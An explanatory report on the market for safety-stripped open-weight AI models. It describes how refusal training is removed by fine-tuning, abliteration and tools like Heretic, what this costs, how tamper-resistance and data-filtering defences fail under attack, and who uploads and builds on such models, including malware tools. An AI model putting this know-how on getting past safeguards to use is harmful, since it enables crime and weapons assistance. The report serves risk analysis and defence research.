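# The commercial market for safety-stripped versions of open-weight AI models

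## What a safety-stripped model is and what there is to sell

A safety-stripped model is a copy of a freely downloadable AI model that someone has altered to remove its trained tendency to refuse harmful requests. Sellers and hobbyists usually call such a copy "uncensored" or "unrestricted". It will usually explain how to commit a crime when an ordinary chatbot would usually decline. Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, gave unsafe prompts to 20 altered models and found that they complied 80.0% of the time on average, compared with 19.2% for unaltered ones. Most of these copies are free to download, but several businesses still make money from them.

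### Weights and refusals

A large language model is mostly a file of numbers, often many billions of them, called weights or parameters. The WYSU public-radio report *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) likens them to knobs and dials in a machine. A fairly short program turns the user's text into numbers and uses the weights to calculate a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). It picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

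The developer of a closed model keeps this file on its own servers, where users send their questions, while the developer of an open-weight model publishes it. *Guardrails Under Test*, from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, the US military academy, explains that anyone with enough computing power can then run, adapt and share the file, and that nobody can recall it.

Developers teach a model to refuse requests late in its training. They first train it on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. This produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives and has no consistent way of answering. Developers then train the base model further to turn it into an assistant. This stage includes refusal training, in which they give the model examples of requests to decline and adjust its weights until it is likely to decline them.

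The safety training examples for most commercial models are secret, but those for Tulu 3, an open assistant made from Meta's Llama 3.1, are public. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) counts 36 topics in Tulu 3's safety data. They include malicious uses, privacy and misinformation, but also incomplete requests and questions that treat the model as a person with its own tastes.

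Refusal training makes a model more likely to open its reply to certain requests with "Sorry" than with "Okay". The weights that produce this behavior are in the same file as those that produce grammar and arithmetic, and anyone who has the file can change them without the developer finding out. Fine-tuning removes refusals by training the finished model further on a small, chosen set of examples. Abliteration removes them by editing the weights without further training. Merging blends the weights of an already stripped model with those of another, usually to gain an ability such as reasoning.

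Tamper resistance is researchers' term for the effort it takes to undo a safeguard once a model's weights are public. Open-weight models have little of it so far. An international team tested 21 leading ones and could alter every one to get past its protections, according to the University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*. The computing for such work can cost less than $200.

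Stripping differs from jailbreaking, which means wording a prompt so that an unaltered model answers a request it would otherwise refuse. Jailbreaks take skill from each user, and a provider can patch them. Sokhansanj notes that a stripped model is permanently changed, so one person's work serves everyone who downloads it. Closed models can sometimes be stripped by retraining too. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers removed a closed model's protections through the fine-tuning service its developer offered to customers. But the altered model still ran on the developer's machines, where the developer could switch it off.

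### Filters and missing knowledge

Stripping affects only the refusals trained into a model. People often confuse these with filters, which are separate programs that a company runs around its service to block requests or answers that look dangerous. Developers now combine safeguards in training, deployment and later monitoring, a strategy that the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls defence-in-depth. When a developer publishes a model's weights, the safeguards on its own servers don't come with them. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) pointed out that users can bypass even a filter packaged with the model by running the weights with code that leaves it out.

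A stripped model on a home computer therefore has no filter unless its owner installs one. A hosted model may well have filters, and they can even be a selling point. In *Unrestricted AI API + Enterprise Policy Gateway*, Abliteration.ai, which sells access to stripped models, advertises a "Policy Gateway" that lets business customers set and audit their own rules for what the model may do, in place of the original developer's.

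Developers can also leave hazardous material out of the training text, so that the model learns less about it. OpenAI's gpt-oss, an open-weight model from 2025, had this protection as well as trained refusals. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes both, and says that the harmful data removed was especially about biological hazards. Stripping the refusals from such a model makes it willing to answer, but its answers on those subjects will be poorly informed. Putting the knowledge back would take a suitable dataset, computing power and technical skill, and *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* judged this harder than removing a filter.

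How much protection this gives depends on how much data the developer leaves out. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Chinese company Moonshot cut hacking data before it released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in autumn 2026. The company still says that the model rivals the top American ones on coding. Attackers need to write code too, so a stripped copy could be of some use to them even without the hacking data.

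Some developers plan for others to alter their models. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) accepts that testing an open release should cover the ways a malicious party could modify it. The company made its own hostile versions and kept them private. It also compared gpt-oss with other open models on biology and found that, on most tests, at least one of them already scored about as well. This comparison concerns marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what existing models and tools make possible.

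### What else goes by the name "uncensored"

Base models need no stripping, because they never had refusal training. But a base model may continue a dangerous question with more questions in the same style instead of an answer, which makes it an awkward product. Someone can also train a base model into a helpful assistant without teaching it to refuse. Buyers may not notice or care whether their model lost its refusals or never had any. The difference matters a lot when judging a developer, because it shows whether a safeguard failed or was never built.

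The word "uncensored" also covers models freed only from political censorship. The AI search company Perplexity took DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that evades questions on subjects sensitive to Beijing or repeats official positions, and trained it further to answer openly. Perplexity calls the result, *R1 1776*, "uncensored". The training covered roughly 300 censored subjects, according to The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1*, and did not target refusals about crime or weapons.

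Rager and colleagues found that those refusals survived in a 70-billion-parameter version of R1 1776, compressed to 8 bits per parameter. It still declined requests about human trafficking, explosives and cybersecurity, much as the unaltered Llama model did. The models they tested refused similar topics involving illegal activity but differed on politics. The compressed version of R1 1776 also refused ten groups of politically sensitive topics that the uncompressed version discussed freely, and Perplexity had been serving the compressed version to customers until it fixed the problem in April 2025. Nearly every stripped model that people run at home is compressed, so a label that is accurate for the original upload may be less accurate for a later copy.

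Direct tests, such as the one on 21 models, show that general safety refusals are easy to remove. Albergotti (2026), in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, infers that guardrails in general come off easily because political censorship does, but the study behind that article, by the company CTGT, did not test general safety refusals.

The models at the far end are built or marketed for attacks. Hugging Face, the largest model hub (a site where people upload and download models), forbids models designed to break into systems or write malicious code. Stokel-Walker (2026) observes in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that this rule does not clearly cover a model that merely answers everything. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote a popular stripping tool, says that stripping turns a model into "an answering machine" and nothing more.

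### Why a free file can support a business

It is hard to make money selling a stripped model file because copying it costs almost nothing, any buyer could post it publicly an hour later, and a rival can download the same original and strip it again. The price therefore tends towards zero, and most people who strip models do not try to charge for them. Those who want to make money need to offer something harder to copy.

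Computing power is the clearest example. At 4 bits (half a byte) per parameter, a common level of compression, a model with 8 billion parameters takes up about 4 gigabytes and fits on a decent laptop. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro belongs to what Moonshot calls the 3-trillion-parameter class. At the same compression, a model that size would need around 1,500 gigabytes of memory. The Combating Terrorism Center calls size of this order "a logistics barrier rather than a safety property", because it no longer stops ordinary users once somebody with the right machines offers access. A company that runs a model and sells its answers is called an inference provider.

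For some time, few companies hosted uncensored models, though the files were plentiful. In October 2025 Sokhansanj found only one among the 529 models on OpenRouter, a service that gathers many companies' hosted models behind one interface. That left room for specialists such as Venice.ai, which charges $0.20 per million input tokens (very roughly 750,000 English words) for one of its uncensored models, according to 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026). The price is low, probably because any competitor can host much the same file. Hosts therefore have to compete on other things. Abliteration.ai promises that, by default, it keeps no record of customers' data. People who run a model at home already have that privacy, but they need the hardware and some patience.

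A finished application gives a seller more to charge for. Few people who want a flirtatious companion or a tool for writing scam emails care which model it runs on, and many could not install one themselves. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes criminal services that use uncensored models as hidden back ends. Customers pay for the service, while the operator got the model for free. 10a Labs examined hacking tools built on stripped models and found that they were conventional applications. Their makers had added instructions, connections to other software and a user interface, but had not changed the weights.

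Developers who strip models also earn money from custom work. Venice.ai commissioned one of its models from the creator of Dolphin, a well-known family of uncensored models. The free files acted as advertising in this case, because a following on a model hub gets a developer noticed by paying companies. A following can also bring in donations, though these depend on goodwill and are easy to overestimate.

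The people and companies in this market fill the following roles.

| Role | What it does | Where money can come from |
|---|---|---|
| Original developer | Trains the model, adds refusals, publishes the weights | Its own hosted service; normally nothing from stripped copies |
| Stripper | Removes the refusals and uploads the result | Commissions, donations |
| Repackager | Compresses and re-uploads models so that they run on ordinary computers | Donations, if anything |
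| Model hub | Stores the files and helps people find them | Paid services around the free files |
| Inference provider | Runs the model on its own machines | Fees for use |
| Application seller | Builds a companion, a security tool or a crime kit around the model | Subscriptions or one-off sales |
| Buyer | Uses the model, the hosted access or the application | Pays, or downloads for free |

One company can fill several of these roles. Venice.ai, for example, hosts models, sells access to them and pays for new ones. But 10a Labs found that only 24% of strippers also repackage models.

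Buyers have very different purposes, some of them lawful. People quoted by WYSU say that security researchers want a model that will discuss attacks, and that police may want one to simulate a terrorist plot. Professionals like these might instead get vetted access, in which a developer checks customers' identity and purpose before offering them a less restricted model. Customers who could not pass such a check, or do not want to give their names, are left with the market for stripped models.

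### The size of the surrounding ecosystem

The trade in safety-stripped models is part of a much larger and mostly ordinary trade in open models. Hugging Face held more than 2 million models when Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) studied its download records in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, and the 851,000 with at least 200 downloads accounted for 97.6% of all downloads. By September 2026 it had more than 3 million models, 18 million users and 200,000 companies, according to *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026). Nvidia, the chipmaker Huang heads, agreed to pay $12.93 billion for the hub, whose files are mostly free to download.

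About 6,500 models carried tags such as "abliterated" or "uncensored" in July 2026, roughly 0.2% of that total. They are distributed through the same channels as other models. Longpre and colleagues describe a new layer of intermediaries who compress and adapt other people's models, and three such groups accounted for over 22% of downloads of recent models. Hardly any of that work involves removing safeguards, but it means that the tools and audience for a newly stripped model already exist.

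Closed models account for 80% of all usage and 95% of revenue, according to earlier research cited by Longpre and colleagues, so anyone selling stripped models competes for part of a small remainder. The *International AI Safety Report* nevertheless put the quality of the best open-weight models less than a year behind that of the best closed ones in late 2025.

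## How quickly and cheaply refusal training is undone

When researchers first estimated the cost of removing a model's refusals, in 2023, it was up to $200. For models that people run at home, the computing now costs a few dollars at most, and free software has replaced most of the skill once needed. Training a model to resist tampering has so far raised the cost very little. Leaving dangerous material out of the training text raises it much more, but only for subjects that depend on specialist knowledge.

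### Measurements from 2023 to 2026

In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) used one graphics processor (GPU) and less than $200 to cut the refusal rate of Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 to about 1%. In one test, the original model refused 744 of 783 harmful questions, and the altered copy refused five.

In *Badllama 3* (July 2024), Volkov describes removing the refusal training from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 in 45 minutes for under $2.50, and from the 8-billion-parameter version in five minutes for under $0.50. Newer techniques cut the times to 30 minutes for the larger model and one minute for the smaller. The smaller model could also be stripped in half an hour on a free online service. Volkov estimates that stripping a model took hundreds of GPU-hours in 2022, tens in 2023 and minutes in 2024.

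These two prices are not quite comparable. Lermen and colleagues' budget included making the training examples, while Volkov reused examples from earlier projects and counted only the cost of computing. The cost therefore fell by less than the difference between the two prices, although a set of examples only has to be made once.

In a May 2026 test with the AI security company Alice, the Financial Times removed the guardrails from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes without specialist hardware, according to The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026). The model then answered questions about poisons that the original had refused. An altered copy of Google's Gemma 3, to which the ten-minute figure does not apply, answered a question about spreading a toxic gas indoors and wrote code for stealing credit card details.

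In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest test, covering 21 models. The University of Waterloo announced it on 25 August in *Tests raise fears open AI models could be ‘used at scale’* (2026). The researchers tried nine kinds of tampering on each model, with up to 40 settings for each kind. They picked the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test by no more than a tenth. They scored harm from 0 to 1 based on how willing, specific and convincing the answers were. Every model scored above 0.74, and undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters scored between 0.86 and 0.90.

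This damage can also happen unintentionally. Hossain and colleagues also trained the models further on harmless data, as a company might do to adapt a model to its own work, and the harm scores still rose.

Since 2024 the bigger change has been in the skill required. Noam Schwartz, Alice's chief executive, told NPR in the report WYSU republished that stripping used to require a senior data scientist at a leading laboratory, but that a laptop costing about $400 is now enough. The wait for a stripped copy has shortened too. Volkov noted that a good public stripped copy of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 took 20 days to appear. Weidmann, whose free tool the Financial Times used, says he stripped Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. His figure is self-reported and the models differ, but the gap is so large that it is hard to doubt the wait has shortened.

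### How complete the removal is

Stripping rarely gets rid of every refusal. Even at the 80.0% average compliance in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, the 20 altered models refused or failed to answer a fifth of the unsafe prompts. (The preprint of *Uncensored AI in the Wild* had put compliance at 74.1%, a figure that the peer-reviewed version replaced a month later.)

Sokhansanj chose the 20 models from 8,608 uploads found by keyword search, favoring large and recent models from each family, and added five unaltered models for comparison. DeepSeek R1 drafted the prompts, and Sokhansanj edited them into a final set of 50. He avoided the standard public test sets because the people who strip models may have trained the models on them. Nearly all the prompts were plain requests with no trick wording. GPT-5 sorted the answers into six categories, and both partial and full compliance counted as compliance.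 On a sample of 300 answers, its labels for whether a model had complied matched Sokhansanj's 99.7% of the time.

Compliance varied widely around the average. The most compliant model answered nearly everything, while several copies of Llama were among those that refused most often. Model size had no consistent effect. Compliance with requests for harmful instructions, such as phishing scripts, rose from almost zero to more than 75%. It rose least for prompts asking for prejudiced content, perhaps because the people who strip models put less effort into removing those refusals.

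Two things raise the 19.2% average for unaltered models. One poorly trained model complied with 39% of the prompts, and unaltered models often answered prompts about matters that only Chinese law treats as harmful. The average therefore doesn't show that an ordinary open model would comply with a fifth of a criminal's requests.

Fewer refusals survived in a test on terrorism. Adam Hadley, director of Tech Against Terrorism, reports in CTC Sentinel (2026), the journal of the Combating Terrorism Center, that two stripped models complied with 89% and 100% of harmful requests. Two models are a small sample. Users could also get more compliance without modifying a model. Across all 27 models, compliance rose from 17% when the user stated a harmful purpose to 42% when the user claimed to be a researcher and requested the same technical content.

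None of these percentages shows that the answers were good. Volkov points out that the usual measure counts attempts to reply, so a model that produced gibberish could score well. Hossain and colleagues' harm score is better in this respect because vague or unconvincing answers lower it.

### What stripping does to a model's abilities

Carefully removing refusal training seems to do little damage to a model's test scores. Lermen and colleagues' altered Llama 2 scored 63% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, against 62% for the original. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, it scored 83% against 82%. Volkov found minimal losses on similar tests of Llama 3. But in Sokhansanj's experiment, 2.6% of the altered models' responses were nonsense and another 0.6% were errors, while the unaltered models produced neither.

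Careless stripping can ruin a model. When Hossain and colleagues tried only to maximize the harm score, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3, from the Chinese company Alibaba, fell from 59% to 18% on their knowledge test. The stripped model would agree to almost any request but was little help with them. Someone who downloads a free copy from a stranger can't easily tell how carefully the stranger made it.

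Hadley is more doubtful than the earlier researchers that refusals can be removed without damaging the model. He writes that stripping the largest models is uncertain and often makes them worse, and he cites work by Aleksander Fafuła on side effects that change how a model makes decisions. These views are compatible because most of the results showing little damage come from small and medium-sized models answering multiple-choice questions, which are a poor guide to how well a stripped model would handle a long programming job.

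### Training a model to resist tampering

Tamper-resistant training is meant to keep a model refusing harmful requests even after someone changes its weights, which ordinary refusal training isn't designed to do. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi et al., 2024) introduced the best-known version, called TAR.

The developer first gives the model an ordinary safeguard. Then, over and over, the developer simulates an attack on a copy, checks how harmful the attacked copy has become, and adjusts the original's weights so that the same attack would achieve less next time. With θ standing for the weights, the training looks for the θ that makes this sum as small as possible:

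λ₁ × average of H(attack(θ)) + λ₂ × R(θ)

H is a penalty that is high when the attacked copy behaves harmfully, averaged over many simulated attacks. R is a penalty for losing ordinary abilities. Without R, the easiest way to reduce H would be to make the model useless for any task, harmful or not. The two λs set how much each penalty counts.

The choice of H mattered a great deal when the aim was to suppress knowledge about weapons. With an earlier formula, the model resisted an attack for only the first few steps. (A step is one small adjustment of the weights after a batch of examples.) Tamirisa and colleagues found a formula that kept the simulated attacker from making progress throughout the attack. They tested the finished models against up to 26 attacks, many of which had not been used in training, and reported resistance to hundreds of steps, whereas ordinary safeguards failed after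 a handful.

The defense did much worse when other people tested it. Hossain and colleagues took a version of Llama 3 that TAR's developers had published and found that its worst harm score was only 0.12 lower than the undefended model's. Before any attack, the defended model scored about 18% on the knowledge test instead of 45%. Most of that drop came from wrong answers, though part came from answers in the wrong format.

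The researchers then applied seven defenses themselves, including TAR, to three models each. None withstood the full set of attacks while keeping the model useful. Some helped against a much weaker attack, which used at most 64 training steps on data with only a little harmful material mixed in. After some tuning, a defense called Booster cut the harm score of the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 from 0.56 to 0.07. This could help a company that might weaken a model's refusals by accident, but it would not stop anyone trying to remove them.

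A review cited by Hossain and colleagues found that inventors of defenses against the removal of refusal training often report resistance to thousands of training steps or more, while the best defenses last only several hundred steps when outsiders attack them. Inventors can test only a selection of attacks, so an attacker can use one they didn't test.

TAR's developers considered only attackers who train the model further. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) attacked TAR and a similar defense with simple methods that need no further training. The success rate of harmful requests rose from below 10% in nearly all cases to between 16% and 96%. TAR held up better than the other defense, which trains a model so that anyone retraining it for harm also spoils its general abilities. Kuo and colleagues propose extra training that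 lowers these success rates by 10% to 20%, but many remain high.

One explanation is that refusal training suppresses a model's answers but leaves the underlying knowledge in place. An attacker therefore only has to make that knowledge accessible again, without teaching the model anything new.

### Leaving the knowledge out

Developers can avoid this problem by filtering the training text, as OpenAI and Moonshot have done in part. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports the most thorough public test of how well this protection survives tampering.

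Researchers trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text filtered to remove material related to biological threats. The filter first flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list of suspect words. The strictest version removed every flagged document, about 8% of the total. A milder version passed some of them to a small language model to check whether the content was really a concern. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

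The filtered models were tested on exam questions about biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. They did no better than chance on the harder form of the exam, and their scores on unrelated subjects did not drop.

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been removed. The models still substantially resisted relearning it after 10,000 steps, more than ten times as much training as the best defenses added to already trained models had withstood. Further training on ordinary encyclopedia text made no difference to the filtered models, but it quickly undid one of the rival defenses.

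Each attack of ten thousand steps took only about 17 hours on two high-end GPUs. O'Brien and colleagues admit that anyone able to run a hundred steps could run thousands more for little extra money. They expect the text to be harder to get than the computing power. The collection they used, together with its exam questions, had cost its makers more than $200,000, and they suggest that an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars and find expert help. That is a real obstacle compared with the $2.50 it cost to remove refusals from Llama 3.

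However, only one person has to overcome this obstacle. If somebody paid to restore the knowledge and uploaded the result, others could copy it as easily as any other stripped model. Filtering therefore protects best against hobbyists, who have little reason to spend so much on a free upload, and less well against a government or a wealthy group.

Filtering the training data also fails if the user supplies the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when they were given the relevant summary first. A model connected to a search engine could find such text by itself, although they point out that its user could too. A second defense called circuit breaking, which trains a model to scramble its internal processing of harmful material, stopped the models from using the summaries. But no combination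 of defenses withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and gave it the text.

The researchers also trained the models on false biology, hoping that wrong beliefs would be harder to correct than gaps would be to fill. This worked no better than filtering alone, and it often raised the filtered models' scores on the dangerous subjects.

For the commercial market, the most important limit of filtering training data is that it affects what a model knows, not what it is willing to do. Other researchers who filtered out toxic text found that their models were sometimes easier to trick afterwards. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that a model can learn rudeness or obedience from almost any text, whereas precise scientific facts appear in few documents. If they are right, filtering could make a stripped model worse at helping with a biological weapon, but no worse at scam emails or sexual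 role-play, which need no rare facts.

Kawin Ethayarajh of the University of Chicago raises another doubt in The Irish Times, saying that a model never trained on text about dangerous subjects may fail to recognize when someone is using it for harm. This matters more for the original model, which is supposed to refuse harmful requests, than for a stripped copy. The experiment in *Deep Ignorance* cannot settle whether he is right because its models were small, had not been trained as assistants and mostly answered multiple-choice questions.

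### Whether newer models hold out longer

There is little sign so far that newer models are harder to corrupt. The 21 models Hossain and colleagues tested include Mistral 7B from 2023, Llama 3 from 2024 and Qwen3 from 2025, and the undefended ones of similar size ended up with nearly the same harm scores. The finished Qwen3 models were slightly harder to corrupt than their base models, partly because they gave worse answers to harmful questions. The reverse was true for Llama 3.

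Larger models were no safer. After one type of attack, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 reached a harm score of 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter version. *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*, an earlier paper from the research group FAR.AI, similarly found that the gap between what a model will do with and without its safeguards often widens as models grow. A larger model can do more once it stops refusing, so an attacker gets more capability for the same few dollars.

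There is less evidence on the largest models. Hadley reports that researchers have removed refusals from Kimi K2, a Moonshot model with a trillion parameters, and that people have stripped other large models within days of release. In July 2026 he wrote that nobody outside the companies knew whether the newest models would resist stripping. A stripped version of GLM-5.3, a later release, went on sale even though its developer had held the model back for safety work.

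Before releasing a model, developers could test how easily its safeguards can be removed. Google told the Financial Times that all open models face this problem and that it tests its own thoroughly before launch. OpenAI made hostile versions of gpt-oss to test how dangerous the model could become, not how long its refusals would last. Hadley wants every developer of a leading open model to try removing its safeguards and publish the results. He knows of no major release that included such a test, and he thinks a competent team could do one in a few weeks.

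## Volunteers on Hugging Face: who strips and repackages models

Individuals and small groups working for little or no pay do most of the stripping. By March 2026 more than a thousand accounts on Hugging Face had published at least one stripped model, and about as many had published compressed copies of other people's stripped models. Three accounts made half of those copies. The supply of new stripped models nearly quadrupled after November 2025, when a free tool called Heretic automated the work.

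### How 10a Labs counted

The most detailed count, by 10a Labs, covers uploads to Hugging Face from January 2024 to early March 2026. Its researchers searched for 55 terms, some in Chinese and Japanese, and went through everything that 15 prolific uploaders had published. They found 17,727 candidates. GPT-5 classified 3,471 as stripped originals, 8,164 as compressed copies, 547 as merges and 178 as collections of harmful training examples, and rejected the other 5,367, about 30%, as false hits.

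GPT-5 sorted each candidate only once and nobody checked its labels by hand, so the error rate is unknown. When GPT-5 judged whether answers complied with requests in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, its labels agreed almost perfectly with Sokhansanj's. But telling an original from a copy by its description is a different task, and uploaders' descriptions are often incomplete.

The researchers also looked only at public pages on Hugging Face and, for applications, on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They left out private collections and Chinese sites such as ModelScope. This omission could be large, because a third of the uncensored models that *Consiglieres in the Shadow* identified on Hugging Face had also spread to five other platforms. The researchers also counted repositories, the pages for individual uploads, so the same weights can appear in the totals more than once.

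### Many strippers, few repackagers

There are 8,164 copies of 3,471 originals, or 2.35 copies per original, which 10a Labs rounds to 2.4. The copies are unevenly spread. One account, huihui-ai, published 192 originals, and other people made roughly 1,800 copies of them, more than nine per original. The remaining originals average about 1.9 copies, and many probably have none.

Compressed copies give a stripped model a larger audience, because most people can't run the full-size original at home. Copies on other accounts also stay up if Hugging Face deletes the original.

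The study counted at least 1,055 accounts that strip models and at least 1,011 that repackage them. About 24% of the strippers, or some 250 accounts, also repackage. The other repackagers take the models they want from strippers' public pages, apparently without arranging it with them.

About 61% of the accounts that strip models published only one, while the 22 busiest produced 31% of the originals, an average of nearly 50 each. Repackaging is even more concentrated, with three accounts making 52% of the copies: mradermacher (2,905), Triangle104 (936) and RichardErkhov (364).

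These three accounts choose models differently. Mradermacher runs a partly automated operation that takes requests from the public, and its request page has about 3,000 discussions. Triangle104, whose profile and models have since disappeared from Hugging Face, picked models whose names or descriptions contained words such as "uncensored". RichardErkhov belongs to a student who has converted more than 26,000 models of every kind, so the stripped ones are incidental.

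The student also claims to belong to "Team mradermacher", so two of the three biggest repackagers are connected. The mradermacher account describes itself as a team, although Sokhansanj had taken it for one person.

10a Labs also estimates the share of stripped models in each account's output, but these estimates look unreliable. It gives 6% for RichardErkhov, although 364 out of 26,000 is 1.4%. Its figure of 80% for mradermacher may also be wrong, so the largest repackager may not specialize in stripped models.

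Downloads are just as concentrated. In *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj found that five of 1,303 accounts supplied 60.6% of all recorded downloads of uncensored models. Mradermacher alone supplied 9.2 million, or 21.5%.

10a Labs concludes that changes affecting a few repackagers would reduce the supply more than any action against strippers. This is probably true in the short run, but repackaging is largely automatic, so others can take it over. TheBloke, an account that once made many of the most popular compressed models, had become much less active by 2025, yet the number of copies kept growing.

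### What Heretic changed

Abliterating a model used to take some programming and a working knowledge of how language models process text internally. Heretic, a program by Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, reduced the process to a single command. 10a Labs found no models made with Heretic in October 2025 and 132 in November, more than half of that month's stripped originals.

People published about 89 stripped originals a month in the 22 months before Heretic's release, and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after it. The number of accounts that had ever stripped a model rose from roughly 640 to 1,055. One user, MuXodious, applied the tool to 72 families of models in 79 days.

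Heretic's users were also more likely to publish more than one model. About 49% of them published only one, compared with 69% to 75% of those who stripped models by fine-tuning. Heretic's users published an average of 4.6 models each, versus 2.1 for people who fine-tuned.

Heretic probably doesn't account for the whole increase. It produced 54% of new originals in early 2026. If that share held for the whole period since November, about 180 of the 338 models a month were made with Heretic and about 155 with other methods, still well above the earlier 89. Some of those 155 may also have been made with Heretic, because 21% of all originals don't show how they were stripped and another 17% are labeled as abliterated with no tool named. But the earlier 89 is an average over 22 months, which hides any growth already under way, and uploads were accelerating in the second half of 2024, according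 to Sokhansanj's data.

### What people build with the models

The number of applications using uncensored models grew before the supply of those models did. 10a Labs found 1,643 projects on GitHub that use, recommend or default to an uncensored model. People were creating about 30 of these projects a month in mid-2024, and between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. The rise began in mid-2025, several months before Heretic existed.

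10a Labs attributes the growth to Ollama, a free program that fetches a model from its own online library and runs it on the user's computer. A programmer can add an uncensored model from that library to an application with one command. The instructions for 43% of the applications mention Ollama, while 14% mention downloading directly from Hugging Face. The Dolphin family, which is in Ollama's library, powers 30% of the applications.

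This explanation is plausible, but it rests mainly on timing. AI coding tools also improved in 2025, and applications that use ordinary models probably multiplied too. Comparing growth in the two kinds of application would show how much of it was specific to uncensored models. The data do show that a shortage of stripped models wasn't holding application builders back, since they already had thousands to choose from and used only a handful.

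General chatbots make up 37% of the applications. Cybersecurity tools and document-processing programs account for 16% each. There are also 76 applications for sexual role-play, 16 for writing sexual stories and nine dedicated malware generators. The rest include coding tools and specialized programs.

10a Labs classed 411 of the applications, or 25%, as explicitly malicious. Its definition covers hacking, fraud and malware, but also the much broader category of content that "specifically exploits the absence of safety guardrails". The cybersecurity tools, malware generators and sexual applications total only 358, so at least 53 of the 411 must be chatbots, document tools or something else. 10a Labs classed the other 1,232 applications as "ambiguous". It had no class for harmless ones, so even a program that summarizes a lawyer's files with an uncensored model would count as ambiguous.

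The number of applications also doesn't show how many people use them, and most are probably personal projects with few users besides their developers. GitHub users can mark a project they like with a star, and the 1,643 projects had about 11,600 stars in total, roughly seven each. The 109 applications built on huihui-ai's models had more than a third of these stars, and many of the more popular ones among them are Chinese-language chat programs. Some applications do reach people who could not install a model themselves, since 110 of them mention Telegram, where a user can message a bot.

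### The shift to Chinese source models

In early 2024 almost all stripped models came from Western originals, chiefly Meta's Llama. According to 10a Labs, 1% of new uploads were based on Chinese models in the first quarter of that year, but 55% were in the second quarter of 2025. The Chinese share has since stayed between 43% and 51%. Over the whole period it was 38%, and four fifths of the Chinese-based uploads derive from Alibaba's Qwen.

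Sokhansanj found the same trend with a different search. Qwen's share of uncensored models roughly doubled, from 16.6% before March 2025 to 32.1% afterwards. To explain the rise, he points to Qwen's strong command of many languages and its detailed instructions for further training. The share of Google's Gemma nearly tripled, from 4.2% to 11.9%, perhaps because Google publishes it in several sizes for different computers.

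The change seems to reflect which open models were popular, rather than a preference for Chinese models or weakness in their safeguards. Huihui-ai takes 61% of its source models from Chinese developers, but MuXodious takes 83% from Western ones. Repackagers copy both. Size appears to matter more to people who strip models than the developer's country does. Of the uploads, 41% have between 3 and 8 billion parameters, small enough to run on a good laptop.

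### Why the published counts differ

Estimates of the number of stripped models range from about 3,500 to more than 12,000, mostly because the sources count different things.

| Source | Date of count | Number | What it includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10a Labs | March 2026 | 3,471 | Stripped originals only |
| 10a Labs | March 2026 | 12,360 | Originals, copies, merges and harmful datasets |
| *Uncensored AI in the Wild* | September 2025 | 8,608 | Originals and copies found by keyword |
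| *Consiglieres in the Shadow* | Published 2025 | 11,598 | Models without safeguards, including some that never had any |
| WYSU | May 2026 | Over 6,000 | Models listed as abliterated, probably including copies |

Sokhansanj's count of 8,608 is best compared with the 12,360 from 10a Labs, because both include copies. The 10a Labs count is higher partly because it continued for six more months, during which Heretic appeared. Sokhansanj also searched differently. He included models from before 2024 and used keywords such as "roleplay", "unlock" and "freed", which can match models that nobody stripped.

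The NPR report that WYSU republished gives a figure of over 6,000 models, up from about 600 in 2024, but this includes only models listed as abliterated, not those stripped by fine-tuning. The tenfold rise is therefore partly due to people abliterating models they might once have fine-tuned.

Lin, Li and colleagues mapped 17,104 models and the datasets used to train them, linking each to whatever it came from. They started with 1,218 models already known to be uncensored, 89 uncensored datasets and 82 ordinary ones. A machine-learning program then labeled the others by their connections and descriptions. For example, a model made by training an uncensored model on toxic text is very likely to be uncensored. Unlike a keyword search, this method can find models whose uploaders never mention the subject.

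The program labeled 11,598 models as uncensored. The researchers tested a random sample of 84 and found that all were uncensored, so the true error rate among the labeled models is probably below 4%. The test did not measure how many uncensored models the program missed. Two thirds of the mapped models were uncensored, but the map covered a small part of the more than 700,000 language models then on Hugging Face, so that figure can't be used to estimate the share across the whole hub.

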